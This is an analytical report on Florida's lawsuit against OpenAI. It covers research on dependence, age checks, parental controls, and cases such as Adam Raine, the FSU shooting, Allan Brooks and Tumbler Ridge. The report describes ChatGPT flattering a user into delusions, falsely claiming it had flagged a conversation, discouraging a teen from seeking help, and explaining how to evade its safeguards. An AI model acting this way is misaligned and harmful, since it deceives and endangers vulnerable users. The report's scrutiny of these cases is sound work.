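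The results also complicate Florida's argument about ChatGPT's human-like manner, which the state says OpenAI uses to draw people in. Participants did talk longest to the engaging voice, which supports that claim, but they became less dependent on it than on plain text. Fang and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to imagine the personality they want when they are only reading.

Florida describes this as an MIT Media Lab study and doesn't mention the fact about the trial most useful to its case, that four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The paper is dated 25 March 2025, so people at OpenAI had the results before Adam Raine died and before the company released its most flattering version of GPT-4o that April. OpenAI can't plausibly say it was unaware of a link between heavy use and dependence.

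But OpenAI learned nothing about suicidal teenagers from the trial. Most participants showed little dependence, and the average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. OpenAI could also use its part in the trial to argue that it was looking for harm and was willing to publish unwelcome results. Florida would have a stronger argument about the delay that followed, since OpenAI took until August to introduce the break reminders its safety researchers had suggested.

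### The claim of cognitive decline

Florida also alleges that relying on ChatGPT weakens people's ability to think. Its main evidence is a second MIT Media Lab experiment. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Electrodes on their scalps recorded their brains' electrical signals. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are related.

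The state says "brain activity was almost halved" and that 83% of AI users couldn't remember a passage they had just written. The first claim conflates brain activity with connectivity. The 83% figure appears to come from asking people to quote from their own essays, and represents 15 people out of 18 if the groups were equal in size. People who let a chatbot do much of the writing would naturally struggle to quote its sentences, which doesn't mean their memory had got worse.

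To look for a lasting effect, the researchers had some of the ChatGPT users write without it in a fourth session. These users showed reduced connectivity, but the session had only 18 participants, some from the group that had written without help. This is very weak evidence for what Florida calls "cognitive atrophy".

The participants were university students, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, so the experiment can't show what ChatGPT does to children. Chow nevertheless wrote in *TIME* that the paper suggested AI could harm learning "especially for younger users". In a commentary on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argued for interpreting its results more conservatively.

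Florida says a Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft study supports the same conclusion and shows that excessive AI use "leads to" weaker judgement. But according to its title, which the state gives in a footnote, the study surveyed knowledge workers about "self-reported" reductions in effort. People may well think less when a chatbot does the work for them, but the studies Florida relies on most don't show that this harms them, and they are even weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew.

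### Evidence of benefits

In its account of young users, Florida doesn't discuss research that found benefits. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a November 2025 review that pooled earlier studies, found that chatbots produced small-to-moderate reductions in depression, anxiety and stress among adolescents and young adults. The effects were larger for people who already had symptoms.

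This finding does little to help OpenAI's case. The review covered chatbots that researchers offered to improve people's health, which is very different from a teenager using ChatGPT alone at night. An average benefit also doesn't rule out harm in the cases described in the complaint.

Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the helpline Crisis Text Line, found no study that followed young people over time to see whether chatbots made them more or less suicidal. Most studies tested chatbots with single messages that researchers had written, usually without young people in mind. Zuromski's team also found evidence that chatbots can be too cautious. In one study, only 4% of responses to questions about suicide contained evidence-based advice on preventing it.

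The tests' findings are more alike than their headline numbers. Chatbots usually respond well when a user openly says they are suicidal, and they often refuse plainly dangerous requests. They do worse when the user hints, changes the stated purpose or reveals a problem gradually. All the chatbots in Clark's study rejected cocaine use, but three missed what the user meant by "eternity". In *Fake Friend*, ChatGPT dropped its refusals when the user said the information was for a presentation. In one study that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed, unsafe content increased as the conversation went on.

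This pattern is bad for OpenAI, because distressed teenagers are likely to hint at their problems and return to them over many conversations. But simulations can only show that such a failure is possible. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, a December 2025 study of questions about eating and weight, similarly describes its transcripts as "snapshot examples", since a chatbot may answer the next user differently.

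### What could have warned OpenAI

For the state's claim that OpenAI ignored warnings, the dates matter as much as the findings:

| Date | Research | What it could have told OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate | Questions about eating disorders often got harmful answers |
| March 2025 | Fang and colleagues | Heavy users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it |
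| July 2025 | Common Sense Media survey | Many teenagers had used AI companions |
| August 2025 | *Fake Friend* | ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to users registered as 13 |
| August 2025 | Clark | ChatGPT endorsed one bad idea out of six |
| February 2026 | Maheux's survey paper | Children under 13 were using chatbots |
| May 2026 | Florida Atlantic University survey | Some teenagers reported suicidal or manipulative messages |

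Only the first two studies came before April 2025, and Florida doesn't mention the first, a 2023 test in which 41% of questions about eating disorders produced harmful responses. The center cites that test in *Fake Friend* to argue that ChatGPT hadn't improved. The test could help Florida show that outsiders had raised concerns about chatbots and vulnerable users before OpenAI launched GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen a suicide, because it was about eating disorders.

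Altman's remarks may be more useful to Florida than any of the surveys. *Fake Friend* quotes him as saying at the Federal Reserve in July 2025 that it was "a really common thing" for young people to feel unable to make decisions without telling ChatGPT everything. He called this "emotional overreliance" and said OpenAI was "trying to understand what to do about it". In an earlier interview, he said the memory feature had made a real difference to how young people used ChatGPT. These remarks show that he knew about dependence among young users and connected it with a feature OpenAI controlled, though they don't prove that he knew teenagers were dying.

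From August 2025, OpenAI also had public evidence that ChatGPT would give advice on self-harm and drugs to a user registered as a 13-year-old. That evidence can't show what the company knew when it launched GPT-4o, but it can help Florida's case about later harms and advertising. When the state sued ten months later, OpenAI still claimed on its LinkedIn page that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Whether that was misleading depends partly on the protections OpenAI had added in the meantime.

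## When child protections were added

OpenAI said in April 2023 that it was looking into ways to verify age. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, almost three years after it released ChatGPT, and began estimating users' ages in January 2026. Florida can fairly criticise that delay, but its description of the protections in place when it sued is partly out of date.

| Date | Change | What came before |
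| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 April 2023 | OpenAI states its age rule and says it is looking into verification | An Italian order over the lack of age checks |
| 28 April 2023 | Users in Italy have to state their age | The Italian regulator's conditions for lifting the order |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls and self-harm alerts | The Raine family's lawsuit; a watchdog's tests with imaginary 13-year-olds |
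| 20 January 2026 | Age prediction | OpenAI's plan to allow adult content |
| 13 July 2026 | Alerts when OpenAI bans a linked teenager for violent activity | Florida's lawsuit |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens and alerts about eating disorders | More lawsuits over harm to young people |

### Italy's warning in 2023

For ChatGPT's first months, the main protection for minors was a rule in the terms of service. Italy's data protection regulator objected on 31 March 2023 in *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (Garante privacy, 2023). It noted that the terms reserved ChatGPT for people over 13 but that OpenAI had no way of checking users' ages. It said this exposed children to answers "absolutely inappropriate to their age and awareness". The regulator temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy.

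Five days later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) said that users had to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's approval, and that the company was "looking into verification options".

The regulator wanted more than that, and on 12 April it told OpenAI to start asking Italian users' ages immediately, according to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI also had until 30 September to set up a system that kept out children under 13, and teenagers whose parents hadn't consented. The Next Web (2023) reported that ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April with a pop-up asking users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent, and a sign-up page asking for their birthday. OpenAI had set up a basic age check in 16 days, though a child could pass it by giving a false date.

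The regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to provide age verification, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *ChatGpt*. A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, largely on a procedural point, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, so it did not decide whether the age checks were inadequate.

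A regulator had warned OpenAI about this specific problem in March 2023, and the annulment doesn't change that. The warning is much better evidence of what the company knew than the general press coverage Florida relies on, but the state doesn't mention it in its paragraphs on age checks.

In April 2024, OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without an account. OpenAI said it had added stricter content safeguards for these users, but dropping the account requirement made it easier to attract new users and harder to know how old they were.

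### Parental controls

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. A week later OpenAI promised parental controls within the month, and it launched them on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit. It had probably started building them before the lawsuit, because it said it had already been working on safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Will Add Parental Controls to ChatGPT This Month*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was also looking into how AI companies handled children's safety, as Knutsson noted in *ChatGPT adds parental controls for teens*.

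OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how the controls work. A parent and teenager link their ChatGPT accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off memory, voice or image generation, and stop OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's conversations. Linking also turns on a filter that reduces graphic content, violent or romantic roleplay and some other material. Only the parent can switch it off.

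OpenAI also introduced alerts for parents. If its software detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small, trained team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification.

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, which describes the controls as of November 2026, parents can't read a linked teenager's conversations or see their chat history or live activity. An alert briefly describes the concern but includes no transcript, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide one. Unless the parent changes the settings, OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models.

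The controls' biggest limitation is that they are voluntary for both parent and teenager. Either can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, the parent finds out but loses the controls and alerts. If a teenager never links an account, OpenAI has no parent to alert, and the teenagers most determined to hide something from their parents are probably the least likely to accept an invitation.

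### Age prediction

Age prediction works without a parent's involvement. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), software estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 using factors such as the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how they use ChatGPT. If the software classifies the user as a possible minor, or can't tell, ChatGPT applies extra protections against content such as depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges and advice on unhealthy dieting.

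An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can prove their age with a selfie, which an outside company, Persona, checks. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* describes this verification as an appeals process for the age prediction. Most users would encounter verification only at this point, because those the system classifies as adults never have to prove their age.

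A false birth date is less useful to a child than before 2026 because the software can override it, but it still works if the child's behaviour looks like an adult's. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how often that happens.

By the time OpenAI launched age prediction, it had also added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, according to its entry on Better Internet for Kids, a European Union website. The principles set out how its models should treat minors. These principles and the content filters only help if ChatGPT identifies the user as a minor, whether with certainty or by estimate.

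### What was in force on 1 June 2026

The Florida Attorney General's Office makes its main claims about missing protections in paragraphs 73 to 75 of the complaint:

| Florida's claim | How it compares with the record |
| --- | --- |
| The free version has no age check "whatsoever" | Out of date. OpenAI had been adding age prediction to its consumer plans since January. |
| The paid version asks for an age but can't verify it | Incomplete. Persona could confirm that a user was an adult, but most users never had to prove it. |
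| OpenAI doesn't require parental consent | Wrong about the written rule, which required it for ages 13 to 18. Probably right in practice, because OpenAI doesn't describe any general check that a parent had agreed. |
| Parents get alerts only if the accounts are linked, and only in limited situations | Right. |
| Parents can't find out what a child has told ChatGPT | Right about the conversations, though an alert could tell them that the child might be in danger. |

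Florida doesn't mention age prediction in these paragraphs, although OpenAI had announced it more than four months earlier. "Consumer plans" would normally include the free plan. The state also contradicts itself by alleging in Count IV that children can register with a false date of birth, which they could do only if registration included entering one.

The state's claim is closest to the truth for people who use ChatGPT without an account, since OpenAI says it applies age prediction to accounts. The state could also have accurately written that ChatGPT doesn't *verify* most users' ages. That was still true in August 2026, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026).

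OpenAI has added more protections since Florida sued. On 13 July it said it would alert parents when it banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update to *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of its parental controls announcement. In August it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17 while facing "a string of lawsuits" over harm to young people, according to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

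OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically gives the teen version to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software classifies as a minor. This version reminds users to take breaks and reminds them that they are talking to an AI. It is also not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Florida had complained about ChatGPT's human-like manner 11 weeks earlier. These changes may matter for the injunction Florida wants, but they don't help OpenAI defend against claims about what happened before August 2026.

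### Children under 13

COPPA restricts the collection of young children's data but doesn't ban children from using a website. OpenAI holds that it doesn't need a parental consent system for children under 13 because they shouldn't be using ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?*, the chatbot "is not meant for children under 13", and if a teacher uses it with a younger class, an adult must do the typing.

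The dispute is whether OpenAI has "actual knowledge" that some users are under 13 anyway. Under the FTC's guidance, a company has actual knowledge if, for example, a user enters a birth date that shows they are 11, or a parent reports the child's age. A service for the general public can usually rely on the age a user enters until it learns the age is false.

In paragraph 74, Florida relies instead on an inference from press coverage. OpenAI surely knew from that coverage that children under 13 use ChatGPT, but the FTC's examples are about a particular child.

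The state cites no source for its estimate of tens of thousands of users under 13 in Florida, but the number is plausible. Florida has very roughly 240,000 children at each year of age. If preteens are children aged 10 to 12, the survey rates the state cites (9% at ages 8 and 9, and 20% for preteens) would mean that about 187,000 of these children use AI chatbots:

(2 × 240,000 × 0.09) + (3 × 240,000 × 0.20) ≈ 187,000

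If only a quarter of them used ChatGPT, it would have about 47,000 users under 13 in the state.

The conversations would be the best evidence of what OpenAI knew about particular children. A child who asks for homework help may mention being in fifth grade. If OpenAI's staff saw messages like that and left the account open, Florida would have a fairly strong case. If only software processed them, the court might have to decide whether that counts as the company's knowledge.

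Age prediction could make this question harder for OpenAI, because the company now analyses how people use ChatGPT for signs of their age. By November 2026 those signs included the general topics a person talks about, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. But the system is designed only to separate minors from adults, so a ten-year-old it flags apparently gets the teenage version, even though OpenAI's rules don't allow children that young to use ChatGPT.

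Florida would not have to prove what OpenAI knew if it could show that ChatGPT is directed to children. The state says several of ChatGPT's functions are "specifically aimed at minors", but a feature for teenagers doesn't make ChatGPT a service for children under 13.

### Advice from outside the company

OpenAI says it designed the parental controls with advice from experts, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and advocacy groups including Common Sense Media. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense's AI programs, called the controls "a good starting point" but "just one piece of the puzzle".

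Common Sense recommends that nobody under 18 use ChatGPT or other AI for companionship. OpenAI hasn't gone that far. It still lets teenagers talk to ChatGPT about their personal lives, but has tried to make them less likely to become attached. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Ortutay that the company had looked for "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to develop a relationship with the chatbot.

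After OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would allow erotica for adults, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* argued that AI companies urgently needed age checks that worked on a large scale, using either traditional verification or age prediction rather than a box for users to tick. OpenAI broadly followed this advice. It introduced age prediction in January 2026, while it was still preparing to allow adult content, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026).

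Florida has less evidence about advice from inside OpenAI. None of the insiders it names in parts VI and VII of the complaint describes managers rejecting a staff proposal for age checks.

### Safety, privacy and access

OpenAI says that protecting teenagers can conflict with users' privacy and with adults' freedom to use ChatGPT as they like. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company said it would put teenagers' safety first. In a blog post quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could ask to see your ID*, Altman acknowledged that asking some users for ID was a privacy compromise.

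The conflict is real because any system that guesses ages makes mistakes. As an invented example, suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors. A strict setting might miss 5 minors and wrongly restrict 135 of the 900 adults, while a looser one might miss 20 minors and restrict only 18 adults. OpenAI says it chooses the teenage version when it is unsure, which is closer to the strict setting. At ChatGPT's scale, millions of adults could be asked for a selfie or an ID to lift the restrictions. To limit the intrusion, Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an estimated age.

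Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* accepts that safety and privacy can conflict, but argues that emphasising the conflict can obscure designs that would improve both. It also warns that governments and companies have previously used child safety to justify weakening privacy.

Florida's demands conflict in the same way. The state wants OpenAI to collect less data about minors, a demand that the privacy group EPIC praised in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). But the state also objects that OpenAI doesn't verify ages, and the company would have to collect more information about everyone to find out which users are minors.

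Teenagers also have an interest in privacy from their parents. OpenAI says in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that they have privacy rights of their own. A teenager with an abusive parent might stop asking for help if that parent could read every conversation. This is a good reason to withhold a 16-year-old's transcripts from their parents, but a much weaker reason to withhold a nine-year-old's.

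### Why it took so long

Technical difficulty explains some of the delay. OpenAI said age prediction "isn't easy to get right", which is believable, and detecting a teenager in crisis is also hard. But quiet hours and a switch to turn off memory are ordinary software, so difficulty is a poor explanation for why parents didn't get them until September 2025.

OpenAI's record in Italy also suggests that it can do more when a government insists. Some places require age verification by law, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*. In Italy, OpenAI deactivates accounts that miss the verification deadline, and a parent or guardian has to complete the process for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI presumably has the technical means to do the same in Florida but has chosen not to, which may be defensible on privacy grounds.

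Growth is a plausible reason for that decision, because every extra step at sign-up puts some people off. But the dates are equally consistent with neglect. A company whose engineers are busy with other work may not add child protections until a regulator or a lawsuit forces it to, even if nobody has calculated how many users it would lose. Florida would need internal records to show which explanation is right.

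Some of OpenAI's later choices are hard to explain by growth alone. It gives adults the restricted version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of their age, which risks annoying paying customers. By November 2026, it was also not showing ads to users it thought were under 18.

Age prediction also helped OpenAI's business. When OpenAI announced the plan in September 2025, it said adults would be able to prove their age to "unlock adult capabilities". The company needed a way to tell adults from children before it could sell adults a less restricted chatbot, so the pursuit of growth may have led it to add this protection sooner.

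## Deaths and violence cited in the complaint

Florida describes 13 cases in which people used ChatGPT before a death, an act of violence or a severe delusion. The cases are good evidence of how badly ChatGPT could respond to someone in danger, but most are much weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew at the time. Four have a fairly detailed public record: Adam Raine's suicide, the Florida State University shooting, Allan Brooks's delusions, and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Tumbler Ridge is the only case in which OpenAI's staff reportedly discussed the user before the shooting.

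### What a chat log can show

A complete ChatGPT log can show whether the user revealed a danger, whether ChatGPT discouraged or helped them, and how much information OpenAI held, but not that anyone at the company read the conversation.

The cases cited in the complaint can't show how often ChatGPT conversations turn harmful, because lawyers and reporters look for the ones that ended badly. Some users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Roughly 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, there would be around 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million people, about the number who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. A few terrible logs therefore can't establish that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate, but there may also be many harmful conversations that no relative has found.

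Collections of cases leave out the people a chatbot helped. A contributor to the forum discussion *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* mentions a study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed volunteered that the bot had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers collected their data in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the figure is not evidence about ChatGPT.

The hardest question is whether the deaths and violence would have happened without the chatbot. Researchers told Columbia Magazine that they had no reason to think chatbot use alone could cause psychosis, and suspected that the reported breakdowns involved people already close to serious mental illness. "AI psychosis" is not a clinical diagnosis, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, and people use the term both for new delusions and for existing ones that get worse. This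 is only a partial defence for OpenAI, because Florida doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT was the sole cause of a death, and a product that makes vulnerable people more ill is still dangerous.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after using ChatGPT for about seven months. The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes from his conversations, citing his parents' lawsuit, which is the main public source for them.

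According to Raine's parents, ChatGPT discussed suicide plans with him, helped him hide signs of self-harm and offered to draft a suicide note. Florida says it wrote the note. When Raine said he wanted to leave something out so somebody would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". This exchange is especially damaging for OpenAI because ChatGPT not only supplied information but also discouraged Raine from a way of getting help.

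OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing. It said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards. Florida says ChatGPT never refused to take part in his discussions of suicide. Both statements could be true, because ChatGPT can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation.

OpenAI has described this kind of failure itself. Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, quotes the company as saying that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI's example was a chatbot that first points a suicidal user to a hotline but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI published this after Raine's death and wrote that it had learned about the problem "over time", without saying when it first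 noticed it.

His parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If it flagged them while he was alive, OpenAI had a way to notice him and failed to use it. That would help Florida prove carelessness, but not that any employee knew about him. It is unclear how close the family's case is to trial.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The state says he injured six other people, while Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, says five. The suspect, a student named Phoenix Ikner, had used ChatGPT for several months.

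Florida law enforcement obtained Ikner's chat logs, so the state has better evidence here than in most of its cases. Joshi's complaint, filed on 10 May 2026, describes hundreds of chats. Ikner told ChatGPT that he was lonely and depressed, discussed extremist politics and earlier school shootings with it, and uploaded photographs of guns. He asked how many victims it would take for a school shooting to make national news, and when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university, and then what would happen to the shooter.

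ChatGPT answered these questions. It had advised him to see a therapist and twice gave him details of a suicide hotline, but Joshi says it never passed his conversations to a human reviewer.

Joshi argues that any thinking person who read all of the conversations would have realised that he was planning an attack. That is easier to say with hindsight, because the same logs include homework, exercise routines and dating advice. But ChatGPT's handling of the final questions is hard to excuse, because a student who had asked when a campus building was busiest was now asking about a mass shooting on that campus. ChatGPT had recently mentioned that he had become a Christian, so it could draw on earlier conversations to make its replies more personal, but it didn't use them to recognise a threat.

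The lawsuits are an imperfect substitute for the logs. The complaints from Joshi and Madison Askins, an injured bystander who sued in July 2026, both present ChatGPT's answer about a shooting at the university as a quotation, but the wording differs after the first few words. Joshi's version reads like a summary of the longer text in Askins's. Prosecutors have the original, so the state could resolve the discrepancy by publishing it.

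Florida also handles the evidence carelessly. It quotes ChatGPT as saying that the student union was busy on Friday evenings, but leaves out the part of the answer that said weekday lunchtimes were the busiest. The omitted part is more damaging because the attack began just before noon on a Thursday.

The state also says that minutes before the attack, ChatGPT explained how to operate the gun used in the killings. Joshi says those instructions were for a different gun, which failed to fire. She doesn't say when ChatGPT discussed the gun that killed her husband. The timing could affect the causation argument, because instructions for a gun that didn't fire are unlikely to have contributed to the deaths.

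OpenAI denies responsibility and has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, Law360 reported. Joshi is suing Ikner as well as OpenAI, and Askins is suing Altman.

Nobody has reported that anyone at OpenAI read these conversations before the shooting. Askins quotes a company statement that conversations about plans to harm others go to a small team of reviewers, who may contact the police about an imminent threat. OpenAI published that statement months after the shooting, so it doesn't establish what the rules were in April 2025. OpenAI's response to the criminal subpoena should show those rules, because the Florida Attorney General's Office asked for every version of the company's policies on threats since March 2024, with the date of each change.

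### Allan Brooks

ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks, a Canadian then aged 47, in the delusion that he had made a mathematical discovery that could break modern encryption. The delusion deepened over 21 days in May 2025. Nobody died, but his case has had the most careful outside analysis. Fortune (2025) reported that Brooks had no history of mental illness, so he may be an exception to the researchers' suspicion that such users were already close to a breakdown.

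The state alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that the discovery was real. When he asked whether it was only role-playing, it said no. When government agencies didn't answer his warnings, it told him that a security agency was probably watching him.

He escaped with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini. This doesn't prove that Gemini was a safer product, because it assessed his theory without three weeks of earlier messages. A new conversation with ChatGPT might also have produced a more sceptical answer.

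Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for almost four years, got the full transcript from Brooks. It was longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Adler analysed it with classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories. OpenAI had built and released the classifiers, Futurism reported.

The figures that Florida takes from Adler, 86% agreement and 91% flattery, come from a sample of 200 messages rather than the whole transcript, according to All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions*. If Adler chose the messages at random, this is a minor weakness, since the margin of error on the 86% would be only about 5 percentage points. The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem. A chatbot that helps someone with a recipe may also agree with nearly everything they write, so the figures would mean more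 beside the rates for ordinary users.

Adler's choice of tools may matter more than his percentages. OpenAI and MIT released the classifiers in March 2025, two months before Brooks's delusion took hold, so OpenAI could have searched for conversations like Brooks's at the time. Although Adler is a critic of the AI industry, OpenAI can't easily dismiss the method because the company helped develop it.

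He also found that ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI, which was false and something ChatGPT couldn't do. Brooks then contacted OpenAI's support team himself and received several automated replies before he reached a person. OpenAI then had notice of his case, but only after the harm had occurred.

Brooks and others sued OpenAI in November 2025. The company called the cases heartbreaking and said it trained ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards support. It is unclear whether a court has ruled on Brooks's claims.

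### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims were children, according to *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026). Florida says she killed nine people, probably counting her own death.

Eight months earlier, over several days in June 2025, she had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations for human review. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised by The Decoder. OpenAI banned her account.

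OpenAI said it refers users to the police only when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to an Associated Press story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). It said it had not identified credible or imminent planning in her case. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

There are good reasons for a high threshold. Novelists and gamers also describe gun violence, and a company that reported all of them would expose innocent people to police attention and make real threats harder to find. But a rule that requires an imminent threat will almost always miss someone who is months away from acting. OpenAI could also have taken milder steps, such as watching for her return. It took the conversations seriously enough to ban her, but the ban did not keep her off ChatGPT.

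OpenAI's own defence implies that she was using the chatbot again that autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the company says she complained about its newer updates after a series of cautious answers. OpenAI also says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively.

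ChatGPT turned down her requests more than 1,800 times, which makes it hard to argue that it simply did whatever she asked. But that count doesn't show how many dangerous requests it answered. The refusals also cast some doubt on OpenAI's claim that it had no reason to call the police. If many of them came after June, OpenAI had much more information by the winter than its employees had when they debated her case. In September 2026, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had told her how to get around its safeguards on violent scenarios, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*.

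Outsiders may soon be able to check both accounts against the logs. OpenAI and Altman fought to keep the logs secret, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in California ordered their release in early December 2026, with only narrow redactions.

Altman apologised to the town in April 2026, writing that an apology was "necessary to recognize the harm and irreversible loss" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has not accepted legal responsibility. In September, lawyers announced 30 new suits by witnesses to the shooting. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

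Later that month OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argued that they belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The provincial government has since become a plaintiff too. On 7 December, OpenAI also argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" about a patient who threatens an identifiable person.

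This case is Florida's best evidence that OpenAI had notice of a dangerous user, but the state gives it one sentence in its list of violent incidents and doesn't mention the staff debate. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI put growth first, because calling the police about one user would have cost the company almost nothing in subscriptions, and nobody has reported that money came up in the discussion.

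### The other cases

Florida's nine remaining cases vary a lot in how closely they connect ChatGPT to the harm:

- **Suicide and drug use.** Joshua Enneking and Zane Shamblin died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged them. Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that a dangerous combination of drugs was safe.
- **Killings and an attack.** These include the deaths of two University of South Florida students, killings in which the user had become paranoid, and a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas.
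- **Delusion.** Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was living in a false reality.

Some of these accounts come from lawsuits by relatives, and the state hasn't tested them. In the South Florida case and one other, Florida stresses questions about hiding a crime or explaining injuries. Answers to such questions could obstruct the police but may not have helped cause a death.

Enneking's case resembles Brooks's in one respect. ChatGPT allegedly told him it would alert the authorities if he described a specific and imminent plan for suicide, and then didn't. In the statement Askins quotes, OpenAI says it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. If that was already its policy, ChatGPT had promised an intervention that OpenAI would not make. Such a false promise is dangerous because a person in crisis may wait for help that isn't coming. Florida could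 also use the promise in its deception case, which currently focuses on the company's advertising and ChatGPT's human-like manner.

### Did five users have the same flattering model?

In paragraph 169 of the complaint, Florida says GPT-4o was the model used by Raine, Enneking, Van Rootselaar, Nelson and Brooks. It then quotes OpenAI's "overly supportive but disingenuous" admission, which was only about the update of late April 2025 that the company withdrew within days. The dates of the main cases don't fit:

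| Case | Date | Model | GPT-4o launch, 13 May 2024 | Update of 24–25 April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam Raine | Died by 15 April 2025 | GPT-4o | After | Before |
| Florida State University | 17 April 2025 | Not named in the complaint | After | Before |
| Allan Brooks | May 2025 | GPT-4o | After | After its withdrawal |
| Tumbler Ridge | Flagged in June 2025; shooting on 10 February 2026 | GPT-4o, according to Florida; later use unclear | After | After its withdrawal |

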